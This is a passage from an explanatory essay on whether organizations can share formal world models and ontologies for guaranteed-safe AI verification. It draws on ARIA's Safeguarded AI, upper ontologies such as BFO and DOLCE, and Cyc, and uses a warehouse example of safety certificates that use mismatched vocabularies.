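# Sharing formal world models for AI safety specifications across organizations

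## What a safety guarantee takes from its world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers try to prove, not just test, that an AI system stays within stated limits. Such a proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Good world models are expensive to build, and systems from different organizations often act in the same surroundings, such as roads, electricity grids and factory floors. It would help if organizations could share one model, or translate between their existing models, so that one organization's proof would be useful to the others.

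Computer scientists have worked for decades on the closely related problem of giving databases and reasoning programs a common formal vocabulary. Whether their experience applies here depends on what a safety proof takes from its world model.

### The three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines this family of approaches by three components: a world model, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The safety specification formally states, in the world model's vocabulary, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a *certificate*, which is checkable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to that world model. The certificate may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or, more weakly, an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computer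 runs longer.

Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should err by allowing more behaviour than can really occur. For a self-driving car, the model that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch includes the car's other components, the road layout, the weather, the time of day, and the people and vehicles nearby with their likely behaviour.

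Some properties need no world model. A verifier can prove that an image classifier keeps its answer when someone alters a few pixels, because that property concerns only inputs and outputs. Physical harm is different, since it happens out in the world, some way downstream of anything the system outputs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification that limits it. In slightly simplified notation:

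Probability over ω that [ some v in V has Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController)(ω) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing)(ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for the circumstances the controller does not choose. For each set of circumstances, the model yields two histories, one with the AI in charge and one in which it does nothing. The specification counts those circumstances against the AI if someone is harmed in the first history but not in the second. The total probability of all such circumstances must stay below one in ten thousand.

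Much of this inequality comes from the world model. V is the set of those who can come to harm, Harmed is a condition on the model's states, and WorldModel is the rule that turns a controller and a set of circumstances into a history. Substituting a different V or a different rule changes the inequality's meaning, even though its notation stays the same.

Every certificate is therefore relative to a model. The proof is about WorldModel, and a checker can confirm it without examining any real vehicle. It does not establish that the result holds in the building where the vehicles run. The model of the AI system can also differ from the system itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to building structured arguments that a system is safe, includes the match between the verified model and the implemented system among its criteria for judging formal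 verification.

Testing has the same weakness, but it is harder to see. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The record is evidence of a low failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and it would no longer be good evidence if human drivers began to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. With a world model, developers at least have to write such assumptions down, so another organization can read and dispute them.

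### What remains when the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on how much a faulty model can weaken a safety guarantee. Suppose that a policy (the rule by which the system picks its actions) provably meets its specification over n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The model is then right at every step with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and whenever it is, the proof applies to the real world, so the policy is safe over n steps with at least that probability.

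With ε = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100,000, the bound is about 0.90. A vehicle controller that acts ten times a second takes 100,000 steps in under three hours. If ε is ten times larger, the bound for the same number of steps falls to about 0.37.

The bound is pessimistic, since a wrong model need not lead to an accident. But it shows that even a flawless proof gives a guarantee no better than ε allows. The value of ε is someone's judgement of how well the model fits a particular place, not something the verifier computes. An organization that accepts another's certificate also accepts that judgement, and may be applying it to a place the other organization never studied.

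How much trust the judgement deserves depends on how the model came about. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no explicit model. The assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which its builders can test against models that people have written.
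- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, which means, roughly, that they leave out detail but no possible behaviour.
- Level 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Sharing mainly concerns the middle levels of this scale, where a model consists largely of named variables and stated relations that people can compare and argue about. One company can copy another's black-box simulator, but the simulator has no named parts to compare with those in the company's own model. At level 5 there is nothing to share. A single system can also mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

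Human behaviour is the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose using *nondeterminism* instead. The model contains a set of behaviours that a person might show, with no probabilities attached, and the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every one of them. A larger set is a safer assumption but makes the proof harder, and two careful teams could easily choose different sets.

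Critics question how strong the resulting guarantees can be. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the approach to the simulations structural engineers use to estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges, and notes that guaranteed safe AI aims to go far beyond them. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the related worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, with the guarantee weakened to match, and that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. They add that any method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, which a world model makes explicit.

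The last answer is the best of the three, but it justifies only an organization's use of its own model. An outsider who wants to rely on the certificate may not share the model's assumptions, even if they are explicit and reasonable.

### Language, vocabulary and model

A world model has to name the things it describes. An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, together with *axioms*, statements stipulated to be true, which limit what the terms can mean. An ontology for a warehouse might have the classes Person, Vehicle and Forklift and the relation *strikes*, with axioms that every Forklift is a Vehicle and that nothing is both a Vehicle and a Person. This would be a *domain ontology*, which covers a single subject, such as warehouses, anatomy or electricity grids. An ontology alone predicts nothing, so to get a world model, builders must add a dynamics, the rule by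 which one state leads to the next, and supply the numerical values.

Organizations that talk of sharing a model may mean a modelling language (a notation with a fixed mathematical meaning), a vocabulary, or one particular model with its dynamics and parameters. Each is a larger commitment than the one before, and organizations that agree on one may still disagree on the next.

Suppose two companies both write their models as Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between states with probabilities that depend on the action it chooses. Their software can exchange files, and each company can run the other's proofs through its own checker. But the formalism doesn't determine what the states are. One company may record where every person in the building stands, while the other records only whether the aisle ahead is clear, and both models would be valid.

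Now suppose that the companies also agree on the vocabulary, including every axiom, so that Person, Vehicle and *strikes* mean the same in both models. They want to verify the same controller for the same vehicle. The vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs one second and one metre to stop. The controller brakes as soon as a person comes within 2.5 metres.

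The model at one company lets a person walk towards the vehicle at up to 1 metre per second. Vehicle and person then cover at most 2 metres between them in the second before the vehicle stops, so the proof succeeds with half a metre to spare. At the other company the limit is 2 metres per second, between a brisk walk and a jog. Person and vehicle could cover 3 metres between them in that second, so they meet after about 0.8 seconds, while the vehicle is still moving. A verifier therefore certifies the controller in the first model and finds a counterexample in the second. The models differ only in this speed limit, and comparing their ontologies would not reveal the difference because the ontologies are identical.

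Agreement can also fail within one organization. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a system's perception models, planning components, simulators, run-time monitors and safety case may each rest on a different reading of uncertainty, operating limits or acceptable risk. Zou, a research fellow at the University of York, adds that modern learned world models are good at prediction but often don't include operating assumptions and safety constraints. If a company shares such a model, the conditions on which its safety claims depend may be left behind in separate documents.

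### ARIA's search for a meta-ontology

The Safeguarded AI programme works directly on the modelling language. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, backs it with £59m, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann describes the aim of its theory strand as a "meta-ontology", a common base for expressing, combining and refining many modelling languages.

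Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes an ontology as a list of the kinds of entities in the world and their possible relationships. A meta-ontology is a framework for writing such lists and models, and does not settle what they contain. Dalrymple names two existing ones, the Semantic Web (a set of standards for publishing data as linked statements) and ordinary differential equations. ARIA wants a more general one. An appendix to the 2024 thesis lists the languages that this meta-ontology should unify, including differential equations, Markov processes, hybrid systems (which mix continuous motion with discrete switches), Petri nets (a diagram notation for processes that run side by side) and several kinds of probabilistic model.

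A model's state space need not be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional, and its dynamics may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic. The framework must also accommodate both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller knows a range of possibilities but has no probabilities for them. If one organization models pedestrians with a probability distribution and another with only a set of possible movements, a proof about both systems needs a language that can express both.

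Ammann is betting on category theory, the mathematics of objects and the maps between them, because graphs, Petri nets and electronic circuits are all diagrams in the category-theoretic sense. ARIA expects the theory teams to deliver a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages.

The plan around the meta-ontology had changed by 2026, but the aim had not. Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that the goal was to develop a meta-ontology rather than an ontology. The reason came from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who had argued that the outside world is endlessly complex, so researchers should build in methods for capturing that complexity and leave out the content.

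ARIA had earmarked £18m for a team that would adapt frontier AI models to tasks the programme needed, such as writing world models and searching for proofs. Frontier models then improved faster than ARIA had expected. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that many of these abilities now seemed likely to arrive soon without a dedicated team. ARIA cancelled that strand and moved the money into tooling, with a wider scope that includes software and hardware verification as well as the control of physical systems.

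The other change is political. In its 2024 thesis, the programme hoped for a worldwide consensus on "gatekeepers", safeguards that let an AI system act only if it comes with a valid certificate. Ammann thinks a timely consensus has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with applications in cybersecurity.

The political change probably matters more for sharing between organizations. Dalrymple had described the tooling as the future platform for a global mechanism that would let different actors check certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. Dalrymple later revised the thesis to add plans for joint workshops and information-sharing with other countries, partly for interoperability. Agreed norms would have given everyone a reason to settle on common specifications, and therefore on at least some common vocabulary.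 Ammann still wants organizations to share verified components, but the pressure towards common norms is weaker than in the original plan.

Ammann compares the most ambitious form of the project to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the mathematical basis of most databases, and to the software ecosystem that grew around the query language SQL. The comparison is apt, and it also shows the project's limits. SQL is close to universal, but two companies that both use it still cannot merge their customer tables until someone works out what each column means.

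ARIA does not set out to supply that part. Its tooling is open by default, but the models that application teams build with it may be proprietary, as the 2024 thesis also allowed. Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to work together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a model of the power grid. A good modelling language makes that connection easy to write, but someone who understands both epidemics and grids still has to write it, and has to be right that "lockdown" means the same thing in both models.

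### Two companies in one warehouse

Suppose companies A and B run driverless vehicles in the same warehouse. Both accept the same safety specification, that strikes on a person must not exceed 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 114 years of continuous running. A's world model has the class Person. B's has only the class BadgeHolder, because B's vehicles find people by the radio badges that staff wear, and B's engineers built the model around what the vehicles can detect.

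A has to show that the whole warehouse is safe, and would like to use B's certificate for B's vehicles instead of verifying them again. Such reuse is ordinary practice in safety engineering. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports a trial in which a team of four examined whether RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker, could use Google DeepMind's published safety argument about scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing its own aims) as part of its safety case. If a supplier's argument falls short, the buyer can add its own safeguards, provided that it can see the shortfall.

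According to Dalrymple and colleagues, one of the main attractions of guaranteed safe AI is that a certificate lets parties with little trust in each other confirm that a system meets a specification they can all inspect. They compare this with the verification that helped make nuclear treaties possible. The benefit depends on the parties interpreting the specification in the same way.

In the warehouse example, B's certificate correctly establishes that, in B's model, the vehicles strike a BadgeHolder at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour. That is the guarantee A needs if everyone in the building wears a badge. But a visiting electrician without a badge is a Person in A's model and at best an obstacle in B's, and B's proof is valid whether or not the electrician is there. In terms of Dalrymple's inequality, the two companies have written the same formula with a different V.

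A common modelling language would not expose the mismatch, because both classes are easy to define in any reasonable language and a checker would accept B's certificate. Monitoring might not help either. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that developers watch a system at run time for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and switch to a trustworthy backup if they appear. But an electrician who moves in a way that B's model permits for an obstacle gives no such sign. How much of B's guarantee A may keep depends on how often people without badges walk the aisles, and B's model has no variable for that.

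## How upper ontologies work and where they disagree

An *upper ontology* defines the most general categories, such as object, process and quality, which its designers intend to apply to every subject. If companies A and B both place their warehouse terms under the same upper ontology, a reasoning program can compare the terms by category and report some mismatches between the two world models as contradictions or warnings. A might then learn that BadgeHolder is a different sort of class from Person before anyone relies on B's certificate.

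Several upper ontologies compete for this job. Four of them cover most of the disagreements that matter here:

- Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is small. It has thirty-eight classes, and none of them belongs to a particular science, as Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg (2021) explain in *Basic Formal Ontology*.
- DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, came out of a European research project in the early 2000s. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues (2023), in *DOLCE*, describe it as a model of the common-sense view of the world.
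- SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is much larger. Its main part has about 4,000 axioms, according to Grüninger, Chui and Katsumi, in *Upper Ontologies in COLORE*, and further ontologies extend it to particular subjects.
- ISO 15926 is a data standard for process plants such as refineries. It is *four-dimensional*, which means that things in it extend through time in the way they extend through space. BORO and HQDM, two other ontologies, share this view.

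The Construction Innovation Hub's *A survey of Top-Level Ontologies*, which supports plans for a British "national digital twin", describes 37 candidate ontologies. Only a few make their basic choices explicit.

### Placing a term

Take the class Forklift. To place it under BFO, an engineer works down from the most general category and answers a question at each level:

1. Does a forklift exist in full at every moment of its life, or does it unfold over time? It exists in full, so it is a *continuant*. A delivery run has an early part and a late part, so it is an *occurrent*.
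2. Does it depend for its existence on some other thing, as a colour depends on the thing that has it? It doesn't, so it is an *independent continuant*.
3. Does it always contain matter? It does, which makes it a *material entity*. The gap between two shelves is an immaterial *site*.
4. Is it a single, causally connected whole? It is, so it is an *object*. A fleet of forklifts is an *object aggregate*.

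The engineer then adds one axiom: anything that is a Forklift at some time is also an object at that time. The class then inherits BFO's axioms about objects and every category above them. Nothing is both a continuant and an occurrent, so no forklift is a process. A forklift can take part in processes and have qualities, such as a weight, which cease to exist when the forklift does.

DOLCE has almost the same top-level division, under the names *endurant* and *perdurant*. Suppose that an engineer declares every Strike to be a perdurant. Two of DOLCE's axioms then apply to it. In slightly simplified notation:

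Perdurant(x) and Present(x, t) → some y has Participates(y, x, t)

Participates(y, x, t) → Present(y, t) and Present(x, t)

The first axiom guarantees that every strike has a participant, and the second that whatever takes part in a strike exists at the time. Suppose A's incident log shows forklift 7 in a strike on Tuesday, while B's asset register lists the same forklift as dismantled for scrap on Monday. A reasoner will report a contradiction, although neither company wrote a rule about scrapped vehicles.

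Such inferences are useful but very general. They detect records that contradict each other, much as a spreadsheet detects text in a number column. Modellers still have to specify the dynamics of the world model themselves.

Otte and colleagues treat "medical doctor" as shorthand for a person who bears a doctor role, and a careful engineer would treat BadgeHolder the same way. In BFO, a *role* is something its bearer can lose without any physical change. DOLCE's definition is more useful here because it implies that whatever holds a role also exists at some time without holding it. If B's engineers classify BadgeHolder as a role, A's reasoner can therefore derive that every badge holder is at some time a person without a badge, whom B's certificate does not cover.

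But the derivation depends on B's engineers choosing the right category. They might well have declared BadgeHolder to be a kind of object, since it is what their vehicles detect. The combined model would still be consistent, and A would get no warning.

### One thing or two

Upper ontologies disagree mainly about old philosophical questions. *Foundational ontologies in action* (Borgo, Galton and Kutz, 2022) introduces a journal issue in which the designers of seven upper ontologies each modelled the same everyday situations. The editors had noticed that engineers working on the same topic from the same upper ontology could produce mutually inconsistent models. They called this "puzzling if not discouraging", since upper ontologies are meant to make models fit together.

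In one of the situations, someone replaces a leg of a wooden table, and later someone demolishes the table, though the wood survives. Philosophers usually discuss the same problem with a statue and its clay, asking whether they are one thing or two things in the same place.

The BFO team's model treats the table and its wood as one object. BFO has no relation for what a thing is made of. A portion of wood is a table for as long as it bears a "table function". The table loses one leg and gains another, and when the demolition destroys the function, the wood still exists but is no longer a table.

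In DOLCE, the table and its wood are two things, because they have different histories and survive different changes. The wood *constitutes* the table at a given time. After the repair, a slightly different quantity of wood constitutes the same table. After the demolition, the table no longer exists, but the wood does. A search for every physical thing in the room heavier than ten kilograms would list the table and its wood separately under DOLCE, but as one entry under BFO.

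A third answer, from four-dimensional ontologies, is that the table is the whole region of space and time it fills, from the workshop to its demolition. The wood fills another region, which starts earlier and ends later. The two regions overlap for a period, as two roads may share a stretch of tarmac, and the overlap is a temporal part of both the table and the wood. Nobody has to decide whether one thing or two things stand on the floor at noon, since the table and the wood share the same temporal part at that time. This approach gives ordinary objects temporal parts, which BFO and DOLCE rule out.

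All three answers are coherent, and engineers can work with any of them for many purposes. More troubling, adopting one upper ontology doesn't settle how to model the table. DOLCE also allows a model in which "table" is a role that some object plays, and Borgo and colleagues leave the choice to the engineer. Borgo, Galton and Kutz list five general ways to read the table story and note that most of the seven ontologies are compatible with more than one.

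### Categories of reality or of thought

BFO's designers are realists. They want its categories to represent general features of the world as science describes it, and they expect to revise them when the science changes. DOLCE's designers aim to describe the categories already present in human language, cognition and social practice. In *BFO and DOLCE* (2017), Guarino, one of DOLCE's designers, judges a distinction by its usefulness and by whether people draw it when they talk about a subject, regardless of its metaphysical standing.

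This affects where terms end up, even for a warehouse. Borgo, Galton and Kutz give the example of times and places, which belong to DOLCE's top-level category for abstract entities. BFO has no such category, so places are continuants and times are occurrents. An engineer who maps "the region that the forklift occupies" from one ontology to the other has to change its top-level category.

Guarino notes that BFO's treatment of qualities has moved very close to DOLCE's, and thinks the two teams could agree on a common core that each extends in its own way. The two teams had agreed several times that mapping the ontologies to each other would be worthwhile, but by 2017 they had not begun the work.

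### What a safety specification inherits

If B's workshop fits new brakes to a certified forklift, it can still be the certified vehicle under DOLCE, because an object may survive a change in its matter. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) applies this idea to a robot, whose iron may all be replaced over time without changing its identity. The engineers decide what carries the identity. For the table, Borgo and colleagues assumed that it was the tabletop.

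In a four-dimensional ontology, the forklift before the repair and the forklift after it are two temporal parts of a single object that extends through time. If B attaches the certificate to the earlier part, someone has to argue that it also covers the later one. ISO 15926 also distinguishes things whose identity depends on their material from things whose identity depends on their function, so "the pump at this point in the plant" remains the same thing when crews replace the physical pump.

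The four-dimensional habit is safer here, because a database that records "forklift 7: certified" with no dates will still show the forklift as certified after any number of repairs. But the guarantee depends on how the vehicle brakes, rather than on whether it is the same vehicle. The proof in the earlier example assumed that it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the new brakes manage only 1.5, the vehicle needs 1.33 seconds and 1.33 metres to stop, and a person who walks towards it at 1 metre per second covers another 1.33 metres in that time. The total is 2.67 metres, but the controller brakes at a distance of 2.5 metres. The proof therefore fails, even though every ontology on the list could count this as the same vehicle.

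In a second, subtler case from the journal issue, Mr. Potter teaches a school class and resigns before the spring break, and Mrs. Bumblebee takes over after it. The DOLCE team models one teacher role that exists throughout, held first by Potter, then by nobody, then by Bumblebee. The BFO team models two roles, because a role in BFO cannot exist without a bearer. Potter's role ceases to exist when he resigns, and Bumblebee's begins when the school appoints her.

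Now replace the teacher with an aisle supervisor, whose presence is a safety requirement:

For every time t: if a supervisor role exists at t, then some person holds it at t.

Between shifts, after one supervisor has left the post and before the next takes over, the DOLCE version of this requirement is violated, as it should be. The BFO version is still satisfied, because no supervisor role exists then and the condition is never triggered. Translating the rule by matching "role" to "role" would therefore disable it just when it is needed. The remedy is to tie the rule to the aisle, so that somebody must bear a supervisor role whenever the aisle is open. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that BFO has no well-developed treatment of positions as distinct from the roles of the people who fill them.

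Motion raises a similar difficulty. One of the shared situations is a man who walks, speeds up and breaks into a run, which is behaviour that a pedestrian model has to bound. The DOLCE team attached speed to the event. In YAMATO, a Japanese upper ontology, speed belongs to a process that can change as it unfolds. Three other teams represented the speeding-up phase as fast walking without acceleration, because in their ontologies an event has its properties as a whole and cannot change. A company whose specification limits how quickly pedestrians can accelerate would have to extend those three models before it could state the limit.

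Hazards are harder still to classify, because safety engineers use the word for several kinds of thing. Under BFO, a forklift mast's capacity to crush someone is a *disposition*: it exists because of the forklift's physical make-up, even if the mast never crushes anyone, and it ends only if the forklift physically changes. BFO would record the wetness of a floor as a *quality* of the floor, and a near miss as a *process*. A forklift that blocks a fire exit doesn't fit any of these categories well, because it stops being a hazard as soon as someone drives it away, with no physical change to the forklift. By BFO's definitions, this hazard looks more like a *role*.

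How an ontology classifies hazards changes what a requirement such as "there are no hazards in aisle 4" means. If hazards are processes, an uneventful hour satisfies the requirement, even if someone was driving a forklift recklessly. If they are conditions, mopping up a spill may be enough. If they are dispositions, someone has to alter the forklift or take it out of the aisle, and telling people to keep their distance does not help. A limit such as 10⁻⁶ per hour makes sense for events but not for dispositions, which have no rate.

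DOLCE has no separate category for dispositions, and Guarino argues that none is needed. A glass is fragile because of its crystalline structure, which is a quality, and a law of nature connects that structure with shattering. Many ordinary qualities can also be described as dispositions, such as mass, which is a disposition to keep moving at the same velocity. On this view, a company that translates B's hazards into DOLCE should turn each disposition into a quality and put the law into the dynamics of its world model. That is a reasonable place for the law, but a mapping that only pairs up class names would leave it out.

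### How consistently experts classify

All of this assumes that different engineers put the same term in the same category. Stevens, Lord and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes*. They invited 16 contributors to BFO, who should be very good at this task, and eight completed the survey. Each placed 46 everyday travel terms, such as "bus driver" and "airplane flight", under BFO classes. Each term came with a short explanation, and participants could look things up.

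On average, 51% of the experts' answers matched the researchers' classification, and 69% matched the experts' own majority vote. The majority differed from the researchers on 19 of the 46 terms. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.52.

Agreement varied widely from term to term. Everyone agreed on ten terms, including "person" (an object), "tourist" (a role) and "drinking a beer" (a process). On nine terms, none of the experts agreed with the researchers, and seven of these concerned regions of space or of space and time. For "vacation location", the researchers had chosen *spatial region* and most experts chose *site*.

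Warehouse specifications contain many such terms, including "exclusion zone". In BFO, an exclusion zone could be a site, which can take its position from a material thing, or a spatial region, which stays where it is. A zone that is a site around a forklift moves with the forklift. "No person enters the zone" is therefore a different requirement depending on which category an engineer chooses, and on this evidence two competent engineers could easily choose differently.

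The study probably overstates the difficulty an ordinary project would have. The researchers selected terms to cover 23 of BFO's classes, including rare ones that most projects never use. The experts worked alone and could not ask what a phrase meant. Every participant also saw the questions in the same order, with some of the hardest at the end. Scores are higher with partial credit for a nearby category, at 70% against the researchers' answers and 81% against the majority's. But the participants were BFO contributors, and Stevens and colleagues expect specialists in other subjects to do worse.

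They also point out that a mistake does little harm if one team makes it consistently within one ontology, but causes damage when teams combine their work. If two ontologies put the same term under categories that exclude each other, a reasoner may find a contradiction that makes large parts of the merged ontology unusable. If the categories are compatible, there is no contradiction, but queries return wrong or incomplete answers.

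This complicates any plan in which each organization maps its own data into a common framework. The Construction Innovation Hub survey requires that independent mappings of the same content be equivalent under such plans. The experts' answers met that standard for only some of the terms. The experts tended to be less confident where they agreed less, so a project could at least ask engineers to flag doubtful cases for discussion.

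### Language models on the same task

If people are inconsistent, perhaps one language model could classify everything consistently. In *Large language models and foundational ontologies*, Garbacz tried this with GPT-4 in November 2023. The prompts included the DOLCE team's formal versions of the shared situations, such as the table and the teacher, as examples. GPT-4 had to formalize 42 other short texts, seven for each of six situations, in the same style.

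Of the 42 results, 38 were grammatical, and 37 of those were free of internal contradictions and consistent with DOLCE's axioms. But only 23 expressed what the text meant, so 14 wrong translations had passed every logical check. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but the check will still be weak, because an upper ontology's axioms are so general that a great many wrong models satisfy them.

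*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) tested translation between upper ontologies. It used a mapping from IES, a four-dimensional defence standard, to HQDM and BFO, and an automated reasoner had certified this mapping. The paper gave 12 queries to two versions of Qwen3-Coder, an open 30-billion-parameter model. One version had extra training on IES. For each IES class, the model had to pick the best counterpart or answer that there was none.

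Both versions wrongly matched "Event" in IES with "event" in HQDM. An event in HQDM has no duration and only marks where something begins or ends. The models did well where simply comparing names would also have worked, and failed where the standards truly differ. The paper concludes that such a model is useful for proposing candidate matches but should not be used to judge them.

Twelve queries are very few, as the paper acknowledges, and neither test used a model close to the frontier of late 2026. Stronger systems may well interpret HQDM's notion of an event correctly. But *The mercurial top-level ontology of large language models* (undated) reports that the categories implicit in text from GPT models are ambiguous and inconsistent, though they resemble those of existing upper ontologies in some respects. A project that uses a language model would still need to commit to one upper ontology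 and record each decision, so that the same question gets the same answer later.

### Partial mappings with proofs

However, two companies may not need to agree on everything. A specification about vehicles striking people in a warehouse mentions people, vehicles, positions and times. If the companies can prove that their theories of time and position match, it may not matter that one treats a table and its wood as a single object while the other treats them as two.

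Researchers at the University of Toronto have used COLORE, a repository of ontologies in formal logic, to compare upper ontologies. Grüninger and colleagues treat an upper ontology as a union of *modules*, each of which covers one general subject, such as time, space or process. To compare two modules, they define each one's terms in the vocabulary of the other. The modules are *synonymous* if adding these definitions makes them logically equivalent. The situations allowed by two synonymous modules correspond one to one.

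Finding the definitions directly can be difficult, so the researchers first prove that a time module is synonymous with a well-understood mathematical theory, such as the theory of points in a line. If a second module is synonymous with the same theory, or with a related one, software can compose the definitions and generate a mapping between the two modules. The researchers used this method to connect SUMO's theory of time with the Process Specification Language, an international standard for describing manufacturing processes.

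The proofs also uncovered faults in SUMO. Its time axioms allowed worlds with only a single moment, worlds in which some moments are neither before nor after each other, and worlds in which an interval is part of a moment. The second fault would matter for a safety claim. An engineer who reads "contact does not come before braking" would naturally infer that braking comes first or at the same instant, but the inference fails if the two moments have no order. Three new axioms removed these faults. SUMO's axioms for parts and wholes excluded structures that the designers wanted, so the researchers proposed weakening them. They found no unintended models in DOLCE.

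This is the best answer to the disagreements described above, because it lets a computer check whether two terms match, where engineers would otherwise rely on their impressions. It also lets companies share one module without adopting the rest. So far, though, the proofs are most complete for subjects with a clean mathematical structure. The same researchers assembled a new upper ontology from verified modules, but it has nothing comparable to DOLCE's theory of dependence, which ties qualities and roles to the things that have them. Much of the difficulty with hazards and supervisors involves that kind of dependence.

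The proofs also use only the axioms, without any prior understanding of what the terms mean, as Grüninger and colleagues emphasize. A theory of ordered moments has the same structure as a theory of positions along a corridor, so synonymy cannot establish that two companies are talking about the same thing. The mapping between their time modules could still be proved if B's clock ran five minutes slow.

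## What became of the common upper ontology projects

The Toronto researchers were connecting upper ontologies that already existed. Earlier projects aimed to make such connections unnecessary by getting everyone to adopt a single ontology. None achieved general adoption, although BFO is widely used in biomedicine and has official backing from US defence and intelligence bodies. Organizations commit to less when they share a vocabulary than when they share a world model, so these projects give some idea of how hard sharing a world model would be.

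### Cyc and its local contexts

The largest of the projects is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down, in logic, what everybody knows. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives some examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat expected that about a million handwritten axioms would give the system enough background to learn the rest by reading. By 1995 the team had written roughly that many, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 concepts, and had put in a person-century of work.

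Lenat also suggested Cyc as a standard ontology for the web and electronic commerce. Cyc would link the fields of separate databases to its own concepts, so that one query could draw on all of them, and it would flag impossible entries, such as an employee hired before birth. Companies A and B would want a similar service for their incident logs and asset registers.

At first the Cyc team put all the axioms into one common pool, worded to hold in as many situations as possible. But common sense is full of exceptions. For example, the rule that people can see each other's noses fails in total darkness, and the rule that they can't see each other's hearts fails during heart surgery. The team therefore assigned every axiom to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. Such a package of axioms and assumptions is called a *microtheory* in Cyc. Two microtheories may contradict each other,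 as Semy, Pulvermacher and Obrst (2004) note in *Toward the Use of an Upper Ontology*, an evaluation for the US government by the research organization MITRE. Cyc even contains several theories of time.

To use an axiom from one context in another, Cyc adds whatever assumptions the second context does not share. Suppose that P holds in a context that assumes a and b, and that the second context assumes only a. There, the imported axiom becomes:

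if b, then P

In the warehouse example, B's context would include the assumption that everyone in the building wears a badge, but A's would not. A would therefore receive B's safety claim as "if everyone wears a badge, B's vehicles strike a person at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour". This reading of B's certificate is correct, but Cyc could produce it only if B's engineers had recorded the assumption.

Microtheories are probably the most useful thing Cyc offers anyone planning a shared world model. Lenat's team worked for one organization, in one language, with no outside parties to persuade, yet they still gave up on a single set of statements that would hold everywhere. They used microtheories to specify the context in which each statement holds.

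Cyc's reasoning is less suitable for proving that a system is safe. Most of its axioms are true only by default, and a safety proof cannot rely on rules with unstated exceptions. Cyc reaches conclusions by weighing the arguments for and against them. The team also gave up completeness, so Cyc may fail to derive something that follows from its axioms. This design is reasonable for common-sense reasoning.

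According to Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, the project eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Cycorp, which Lenat founded in the mid-1990s to develop Cyc, says that $100 million was spent on research in the first decade. Liu calls the project a failure because the system never began to learn by itself, as Lenat had predicted it would, and thinks Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse.

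Cyc's customers included Goldman Sachs, according to *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with banks in which Cyc identified a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other from an organizational chart showing that they had once sat next to each other. More recently, Cycorp has sold decision software for hospitals and supply chains. But in these projects, Cycorp's staff interviewed the client's experts and entered what they learned. The clients bought applications and did not adopt Cyc's ontology to exchange data with each other.

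Few others adopted it either. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed. Cycorp released a free subset, OpenCyc, but in 2004 it contained none of the rules that do much to determine what the terms mean, so its users got the terms without most of the logic.

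Researchers still pursue the idea behind Cyc. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) proposed combining language models with a Cyc-style reasoning system whose every step an auditor can trace. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), reporting the conclusions of a workshop of more than 50 researchers in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, write that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource persists. They favour a much less centralized plan than Lenat's, an open framework of knowledge modules with conventions and social structures that contributors agree to follow.

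### SUMO and the IEEE working group

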